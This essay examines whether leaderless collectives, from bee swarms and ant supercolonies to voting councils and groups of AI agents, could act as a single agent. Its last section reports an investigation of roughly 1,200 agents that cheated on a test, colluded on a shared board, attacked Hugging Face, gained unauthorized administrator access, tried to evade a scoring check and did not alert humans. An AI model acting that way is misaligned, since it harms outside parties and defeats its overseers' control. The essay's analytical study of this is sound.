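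Seeley's team later studied stop signals by offering swarms two identical boxes and marking the scouts at one with pink paint and those at the other with yellow. While the swarms were choosing, scouts directed 213 of the 237 stop signals recorded between marked bees at bees of the other colour. Once a swarm had chosen, scouts stopped dancers of both colours about equally, which probably helps bring all the scouts back before the swarm leaves.

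The signals seem to prevent deadlock. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives a model in which scouts discover sites, recruit one another, lose interest and send stop signals. Suppose two sites are equally good and one has a small lead *d* in its share of the scouts. If *u* is the share of scouts who are uncommitted, ρ the rate of recruitment and α the rate at which scouts lose interest, the model implies that

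rate of change of *d* = (ρ*u* − α) × *d*.

The lead therefore grows only if *u* is greater than α/ρ. Stop signals don't appear in the formula because each camp loses the same number of scouts to them. The larger camp sends more signals, but the smaller one has fewer dancers to receive them. The signals do, however, increase the number of uncommitted scouts, whom the larger camp is better at recruiting.

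With invented rates of 1 for recruitment, 0.2 for losing interest and 0.1 for discovery, one site's lead over the other grows only if more than 20% of scouts are uncommitted. Without stop signals, an evenly split swarm would settle with about 16% of its scouts uncommitted and stay split. If stop signals were as strong as recruitment, about 38% would be uncommitted, and any small lead would grow until one site won. The swarm can therefore break the tie without a leader, but only if its scouts can stop one another.

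### Peace without a common decision

Argentine ants form groups far larger than any beehive. Their main supercolony in Europe stretches more than 6,000 km along the coasts of Portugal, Spain and France, and its nests constantly exchange ants, as *Pathogen evasion of social immunity* reports. Unlike a beehive, each nest has many queens.

Ants within a supercolony tolerate one another. *Undesirable dispersal via a river pathway of a single Argentine ant supercolony* describes tests in the Japanese city of Nara, where researchers put five ants from one place together with five from another. Ants from different parts of the city never fought, scoring 0 on an index of aggression. Against ants from three other supercolonies, their average score was about 3.9.

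Supercolonies attack each other where they meet, and ants that have already fought strangers are more aggressive the next time. According to *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles*, two supercolonies would be unlikely to merge even if they ate the same food. In *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant*, Mothapo and Wossler (2011) found that the Argentine ants of South Africa's Western Cape belong to more than one supercolony.

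Biologists define a supercolony by this absence of fighting. *The underdog invader* describes it as the area within which workers from different nests aren't aggressive to one another. The definition doesn't require the nests to make decisions together, and it is hard to see how they could. A nest in Portugal can't tell one in France that food is running out or that a rival is advancing. Each ant attacks the strangers it meets, so the supercolony defends its whole border, but it can't give up one stretch of coast to hold another.

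The supercolony is a little like Bostrom's example of converged values, since all its members follow the same rules and none challenges the arrangement. But unlike Bostrom's moral code, these rules prevent fighting without coordinating much else. A world of AI systems that never attacked one another might likewise be peaceful but unable to respond as a whole to a new problem.

### What makes a group an agent

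The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have developed the best-known account of group agents, such as companies, courts and states. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives three conditions for agency. An agent must have belief-like states, which represent how things are, and goal-like states, which represent how it would like things to be. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs.

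A group can act together without being a single agent. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They share a goal and achieve it together, but there is no answer to what the group would have done if the child had been stuck on a cliff instead. For a company, there usually is an answer to such questions, because it has procedures for working out what to do in new circumstances. Pettit calls this ability purposive flexibility.

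A honeybee colony is a single decision-maker to a fair degree. We can predict what a swarm would do if the best nest cavity were smaller or if scouts found a better one, and Seeley's experiments confirm some of these predictions. Pettit accepts that beehives and ant colonies behave like a single animal. An ant supercolony seems closer to a very large group whose members don't fight one another than to a single decision-maker.

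The members of a group agent needn't agree about its goals or be keen to belong to it. List allows for deep conflicts and power struggles inside a group agent, as long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does. According to Pettit, people must knowingly go along with their part in the group, but a worker may do so only because the alternative is starvation. Bees, by contrast, play their parts more or less automatically. The members of an AI collective could resemble either the workers or the bees, and those who go along only for lack of an alternative may leave once they have one.

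Pettit thinks a human group needs a voice that its members let guide them. Having a voice lets the group make and keep commitments, which bees can't do. The group can authorise a spokesperson, who is a kind of centre. It can also construct a voice from its members' judgements, which doesn't require a centre but is harder than it looks.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three members of a council must decide whether a bloc has broken a charter. They agree that it has if and only if the charter bans a certain project (*P*) and the bloc carried out that project (*Q*). They vote as follows:

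| | The charter bans the project (*P*) | The bloc carried it out (*Q*) | The bloc broke the charter (*P* and *Q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The council is inconsistent even though every member is consistent. It has found that the charter bans the project and that the bloc carried it out, yet it denies that the bloc broke the charter. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit call the general version the discursive dilemma.

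Inconsistency can also arise over time. A party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then have to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Different majorities could support lower taxes, more defence spending and no other cuts, even if each member's own views are consistent.

Changing the size of the majority doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that if a voting rule works for any combination of consistent individual opinions and treats all members alike and all propositions alike, it can't always give the group a set of judgements that is complete and consistent and includes everything that follows from it.

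The council's votes are enough to prove this for three members. A rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can depend only on how many members support each proposition. *P*, *Q* and "not both *P* and *Q*" have two supporters each, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting all three is also inconsistent if the council's judgements must be complete, because rejecting "not both *P* and *Q*" then means accepting "both *P* and *Q*", which implies *P*.

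### What a group can give up

To be consistent, a group has to relax one of these conditions. It could stop treating members alike and let one of them decide, either always or only when the votes conflict. This would make the group consistent, but it would also give it a centre.

The council could instead treat some propositions differently from others, voting only on *P* and *Q* and accepting whatever follows. It would then find that the bloc broke the charter. No member has special authority under this rule, but somebody has to choose which questions come first, and List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about that. If the council voted only on whether the bloc broke the charter, the bloc would be acquitted. The rule also gives some members a reason to lie. Member 2 thinks the bloc is innocent and could get it acquitted by falsely voting no on *P*.

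Such a rule can even commit a group to something that every member opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider a pay cut to fund a safety device. They will accept it only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the pay cut. But each condition has a majority of two to one, so if they vote on the conditions, the pay cut is approved.

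A third option is to leave some questions undecided. If the group votes on *k* propositions and accepts only those supported by more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members, its judgements will never contradict one another. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members reject each accepted proposition, and there are at most *k* of these, so at least one member accepts them all. Because that member's judgements are consistent, the group's are too. But with three propositions a council of three would have to be unanimous, and with ten propositions any council would need more than 90% support. List and Pettit warn that such a group would usually be unable to get anything done.

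Majority voting can also give consistent answers if the members' opinions fit together in the right way. Suppose an odd number of members can line up from left to right so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side and all those who say no are on the other. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, so its answers are consistent if that member's are. Copies of one AI with the same information would meet this condition because they would all agree, but copies that had learned different things might not.

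The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem about when group decisions require a dictator. Suppose a group must handle any combination of opinions, always be complete and consistent, and accept whatever its members unanimously accept. If it also decides each proposition only by what members think of that proposition, and the propositions are closely enough connected, the only possible rule is dictatorship. A group can avoid this by letting its answers to some questions settle others, as the council did when it voted only on *P* and *Q*. So the theorem doesn't show that a consistent group needs a leader, only that a leaderless one has to give up deciding every question separately.

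Honeybees avoid the dilemma because a swarm faces a single question, where to live, and chooses among simple options. An AI collective that ran a world would face millions of connected questions. It could copy the bees' method for some of them, but it would also need a way to keep its answers consistent.

### Groups as a kind of artificial intelligence

List suggests we can think of a group agent as an AI system that runs on social hardware. A person's agency depends on biological hardware, a robot's on electronic hardware, and a company's on people and the rules that organise them. Companies and AI systems both combine inputs from many sources, update their beliefs and have to be reasonably consistent overall.

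List's main concern is responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but nobody received what seemed a fitting share of the legal blame. List thinks we can fill gaps like this by holding the company itself responsible, and that something similar might be right for sufficiently autonomous AI systems.

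List acknowledges that the comparison also has limits. What a company believes and does depends entirely on its rules and on what its members think and do. An AI system's designers influence it but aren't parts of it. A collective of AI systems would resemble an AI system in its hardware and a company in its structure. List notes that researchers of multi-agent systems have mostly studied how the agents interact and have focused less on whether the whole becomes an agent.

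Even a human mind may not have a centre. The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins argues that columns of neurons in the brain each build their own model of the world and settle disagreements by something like voting. As Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) summarise his view in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*, we consciously perceive the result of the vote. If he is right, a person can perceive a coffee cup without any central part of the brain deciding what it is, so we can't argue that a singleton needs a central decision-maker because minds have one.

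Not everyone accepts that groups are agents. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist and compares List and Pettit's account with Michael Tomasello's work on how humans evolved to coordinate their intentions. For the question of a singleton, though, what the members can do together matters most. A council that can disarm any rebel is just as hard to resist whether or not it has beliefs of its own.

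### Which leaderless structures could be singletons

A structure may be able to decide for the whole and still lack the supremacy that Bostrom requires:

| Structure | Can it decide for the whole? | Can it stop its strongest parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Ant supercolony | No | No, there is no common response |
| Honeybee-style quorum | Yes, on simple questions | Only if enough members act together |
| Council that must be unanimous | Only when everyone agrees | No, if the offender has a vote |
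| Council that votes on premises | Yes | Yes, if it controls forces that no coalition of members can defeat |
| Universal moral code | Yes, if it is detailed enough | Yes, if its followers can detect and defeat defectors |
| Dictatorship | Yes | Only if the dictator's forces obey |

Having a centre therefore isn't sufficient for a singleton, and doesn't seem necessary either. A dictator whose generals can refuse orders has less control than a council whose members can't refuse its decisions. A council that must be unanimous is a loose hierarchy even if its members never disagree, because any member could block action against itself.

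The moral code is the most fully leaderless case. Worker policing in honeybees is a small-scale example, since the workers enforce a rule without orders. To be a singleton, a society with such a code would also need to coordinate against a defector too strong for any one follower to stop, and to decide cases the code didn't foresee. It would probably need something like the council's procedures to do this.

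### Speed and splits in a conflict

Someone could object that a leaderless collective is a single agent only in peacetime. One swarm that Seeley's team watched in 1997 danced for about 16 hours over three days to choose among 11 sites. A council that took 16 hours to respond couldn't stop a coup that took ten hours, however strong its forces were. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite research suggesting that decentralised networks are best for solving problems but centralised ones are better for collective action.

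The bees are slow partly because haste leads to mistakes. In a computer model by Seeley and his colleagues, swarms with a smaller quorum decided faster but more often chose a poor site. AI systems could exchange messages around the world in a fraction of a second, so they might decide far more quickly, and Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be as rigid as a large human bureaucracy. But a rebel AI would be fast too, and the collective would need to respond before it did irreversible damage.

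A collective can also agree on some responses in advance. Standing rules, like the one worker bees enforce, would let an AI collective cut off a rebel's electricity immediately. Such rules wouldn't help much against an unforeseen attack, so the members might give a small group emergency powers to deal with one. The collective would then have a centre during a crisis, when that centre could seize control.

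Division is a more serious problem than slowness. Seeley and his colleagues sometimes saw a swarm take off while its scouts were dancing strongly for different sites, and each time the swarm was unable to fly away. The bees then have to settle again and keep deliberating, but they usually lose only time. In a war, an enemy could attack a collective while it was divided, or deliberately divide it by offering half its members a good deal. In the researchers' model, swarms whose scouts were slower to lose enthusiasm often reached a quorum at several sites at once. AI systems that never stopped arguing for their own plans might have the same trouble.

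This objection rules out collectives that can decide only when nobody is trying to stop them, because a singleton must be able to make and carry out decisions while some of its own members work against it. It doesn't show that every leaderless collective fails to be a single agent. Rulers can also hesitate, and an army can split between two claimants to a throne.

Bees have never had to meet that standard, because all the scouts in a swarm benefit from a good home. They also can't copy themselves. In a swarm of 10,000, a quorum of 150 or so scouts, just 1.5% of the bees, can commit all the rest. An AI that could make 150 copies of itself could fill such a quorum alone. The collective could prevent this by counting chips or power supplies instead of minds, but whoever owned the most hardware would then have the most votes, and might become the centre that the designers wanted to avoid.

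## How unified present groups of AI agents are

An AI that filled a quorum with copies of itself would benefit only if the copies voted together. People already run groups of AI agents, some made up of copies of one model and others of models from different companies, so researchers can test how well each kind of group cooperates. Most of the tests are short games, but in the summer of 2026 investigators also studied more than a thousand agents that had organised themselves over several days without permission.

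### Are copies kin?

Copies of one model resemble the parts in a fraternal transition, which joins units of the same kind. The copies share the same weights, as the cells of a body share the same genes, but each has its own instructions and context (the text it is working from). Combining models from different companies would be more like an egalitarian transition, which joins different kinds of units.

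Those partners would be more alike than the two cells that became the eukaryotic cell. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, cite research showing that models from different companies make similar mistakes and similar strategic choices. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured agreement within teams that mixed three families of model and answered test questions. In the final round, pairs from the same family scored 0.77 to 0.80, and pairs from different families scored 0.68 to 0.72. Among cells, the corresponding relatedness would be 1 for clones and about 0 for unrelated cells.

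AI agents that agree about answers can still have different goals. Identical cells keep the same evolutionary interests whatever jobs they do, but an instruction can change what an AI agent is trying to achieve. If one copy of a model is selling a house and another is buying it, they have opposing goals for the price, even though their shared weights may make them negotiate in the same style.

Kundu and colleagues note that agents described as copies are rarely exact copies, because they would need the same base model, numerical precision, controlling software and instructions.

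### Cooperating with something similar

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. They told each model how similar its partner was, from 0% to 100%, and asked it to choose ten times at each level. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and most of the change had happened by 60 to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even when told its partner was identical. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never with a partner described as identical. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

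To explain the six, Kundu and colleagues propose that an agent treats its own change of mind as evidence that a similar agent will change its mind too. Suppose cooperating costs an agent *C* and gives its partner *B*, and let *s* be the chance that the partner switches along with it. Cooperation then pays when

*sB* > *C*.

If *B* is 3 and *C* is 2, the similarity has to be more than two-thirds. This rule has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with similarity in place of relatedness. But a worker bee that helps her sister reproduce passes on shared genes even if the sister never helps anyone, while an agent following this rule gains only if its partner cooperates too. The models' written reasoning fits this account, since it was mainly about the agent's own payoff and hardly ever about the welfare of both. Cooperation of this kind should stop as soon as an agent expects the others to choose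 differently.

It also gets harder as groups grow. Kundu and colleagues found that similarity did much less for cooperation with more than two players, and their theory suggests why. If every pair of agents has similarity *s*, a stable outcome in a group of *n* can fall short of the best common choice by up to

1 − *s*ⁿ⁻¹

of the range between an agent's best and worst payoffs. At 95% similarity, that limit is 5% for two agents, 37% for ten and over 99% for a hundred. These are worst cases, but they mean that near-copies can't count on similarity alone to hold a large collective together.

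Models don't consistently cooperate more when they face copies of themselves. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a repeated game in which players contribute to a common pot. Telling a model that its opponents were copies of itself, rather than "another AI agent", significantly changed how much it cooperated. Long and Teplica warn that such effects could increase or decrease cooperation.

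Copies in the same position tend to behave alike. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), between 92 and 100% of the agents from each of three models fell into the same cooperative type. Of the 540 agents, 141 could stay solvent only by extracting a lot of a resource, which would not have harmed anyone else. None of them took the maximum, and 22 to 32% went bankrupt. Their restraint resembles that of a healthy body cell, though the agents may have been following the cooperative script in their instructions.

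Those agents all had the same kind of persona, but *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) used the context to make agents altruistic or selfish. Altruistic groups did better than the others when the shared resource was scarce, so the context can alter how a group fares without changing the weights. A better test of whether shared weights can keep a group unified would give copies rival owners with conflicting instructions over a long period, which neither experiment did.

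### Same-model and mixed teams

Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*. They built a survival game in which agents explore, mine, build, trade and fight. Some tasks require several agents to act on the same object at the same moment, or one agent to quickly finish what another has started. They compared six mixed teams of three models with the average each team's members achieved when each played alongside two copies of itself.

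All six mixed teams coordinated worse. On average, they earned 3.3 percentage points less of the available coordination reward but 1.1 points more on ordinary tasks. We would expect roughly this from the comparison with egalitarian transitions, since unlike partners bring different abilities but have more trouble acting together. Coordination also depended on which model played which role. A team of one Gemini model and two Gemma models scored 5.0% on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% with Gemini as the miner, compared with a same-model average of 11.9%. Tessera and colleagues treat the result as preliminary because there were only six mixed teams, most of which played ten games.

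Same-model teams weren't good at coordinating either. On the hardest setting, three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the coordination reward, and the average for 13 models was 6.9%. When Tessera and colleagues stopped the Gemini copies from sending messages, their score fell to 5.3%, so the copies could not coordinate just by guessing what the others would do. Hanson's objection to Shulman, that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly, seems to hold for agents with identical weights. Newer models may do better.

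In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents in a mixed group would side with their own kind. Groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families played two games. In one, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes. In the other, they had to repeatedly vote members out, by a majority of about two-thirds, until only a small group remained. The group won or lost together, so no agent gained by favouring its own family.

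The researchers then measured how closely the clusters of agents that agreed with one another matched the model families, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 a perfect match:

| What agents saw | Electing a leader | Voting members out |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family labels | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| False family labels, matched against the labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
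| False family labels, matched against the true families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

Agents didn't split along family lines unless they could see labels. When the labels were false, the agents mostly split by label rather than by actual family. Arbitrary colours had the same effect as labels. The splits also hurt performance. On average, labelled groups used 55% more text to reach a decision, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

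The kinship comparison fails most clearly here. Ants also recognise nestmates by outward signs, but these are body chemicals that usually go with real membership of the colony, whereas an operator can change an agent's label in a second. Apparent loyalty among copies may therefore be a response to a name in their instructions, and someone could divide a collective by giving its members different names.

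The strength of the preference depends on the task. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models gave in to a majority 16.4% of the time when it belonged to their own model family and 13.3% of the time otherwise, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Many accidentally received impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. Some found that they could leave messages where other agents would see them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of the independent AI evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on one shared board in about five days. About 700 of them joined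 an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

About 95% of the 1,200 agents were instances of one internal research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so the group was close to a set of copies. Nobody had appointed a leader. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer began assigning work to others. METR estimates that this agent sent about 20% of all assignments on its first day but only about 5% two days later, when other coordinators had taken over much of the work. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. It had a lot of influence for a single agent but never came close to directing the whole group.

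The agents divided their labour quite finely, splitting the attack into "lanes", assigning owners to projects, and appointing recruiters to find volunteers for risky experiments. They invented conventions as they needed them, including personal mailboxes, which two agents seem to have thought of independently. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing messages cryptographically. At least 19 had published keys by 13 July, but one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

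Agents could object by posting a "hold" or a "veto", but this worked only when other agents chose to respect it. One agent asked the others whether it could email a stranger to request access to some data. Another vetoed this as manipulation, and the first agent obeyed. On a different occasion, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none came. Other agents ignored holds.

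Few agents objected to the attack itself. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it took part. Many recognised that it was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but METR describes only one that refused entirely on those grounds. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them went on to alert one.

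Their motives were mostly practical. METR had an AI model tag the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons each:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how the test would score them | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or access | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
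| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Many agents nevertheless shared discoveries that did nothing for their own task, and METR noticed no free-riding. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments that could help only the others. The recruiters looked for agents whose budgets were running out, or that had already seen an answer they thought would disqualify them. In terms of Hamilton's rule, these agents had a very low *C*. One hesitated over the large budget it would forfeit, then concluded that its own prospects were probably near zero: "Sacrifice rational." Another dropped a risky experiment because it might have made the agent fail its own task, whereas Shulman's superorganisms would have made the sacrifice whatever their own prospects.

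The agents quickly found a way to produce the right answers, but they also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they hadn't reached legitimately. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get round this check, which OpenAI had never implemented. A thousand near-copies that have read the same paper are poor at correcting one another if they all misjudge it in the same way.

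METR's account has its own weaknesses. The records were so long that GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. It made errors, and METR worries that the model may have exaggerated how well coordinated the agents were. One researcher also told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so copies may not develop the same public spirit without training.

### Against the four tests

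To matter as a singleton would, a collective must have no outside rival, be able to stop its strongest parts, bind its parts to a common policy and keep its goals when the parts change. The experiments were not designed to test this, and the message board failed most of it:

| Group | No outside rival | Stops its strongest parts | Binds its parts | Keeps its goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board (METR) | No, OpenAI could end the runs | No | Only by persuasion | For several days |
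| Survival teams (Tessera and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested, though agents could attack teammates | Weakly, through messages | Not tested |
| Voting groups (Del Giudice and colleagues) | Not tested | Could vote members out | Only if enough agree | Not tested |
| Prisoner's Dilemma pairs (Kundu and colleagues) | Not tested | No | No | Not tested, only one choice |

The voting game is the closest of these to policing, and it shows how slow a group without a centre can be. With 25 agents and visible labels, no group finished voting out the required number within 30 rounds, while 8 groups in 100 did without labels. The members being removed had done nothing wrong and couldn't resist, so removing a real rebel would be harder.

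The agents on the message board came closest to keeping the same goals as members changed. OpenAI wiped an earlier board on 6 July, and within two days new agents had started others. Later arrivals also took up the signing scheme. But this continuity came largely from OpenAI, which kept launching similar agents with similar tasks. The agents shared an aim because they all wanted to pass the same test, and METR's evidence doesn't show that they would have stayed together after passing it.

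While it lasted, the board had some of what Pettit calls purposive flexibility. It pursued several routes to the same end, and hundreds of agents switched to a new route within hours when it looked more promising. But it had no settled way to determine what the group as a whole had decided. One agent's objection could stop a plan in one place, while 40 seconds of silence counted as consent in another. The board was a loose hierarchy, with several coordinators whose orders the other agents could ignore.

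None of these groups reproduces as a unit. Researchers assembled the game teams and dissolved them when the game ended, and OpenAI launched the agents on the board one by one. No board produced a new board that inherited its members or organisation, so there was no population of boards for selection to act on.

No group had secure resources of its own either. The agents on the board gained unauthorized access to computers, including administrator rights on one of OpenAI's internal systems, so OpenAI's control over them was far from complete. But they depended on OpenAI to keep them running. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of them stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know the cause but suspects that an outside process ended the runs. Activity fell sharply, and the next day Hugging Face locked out the rest. OpenAI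 says it has since deactivated and encrypted the internal model.
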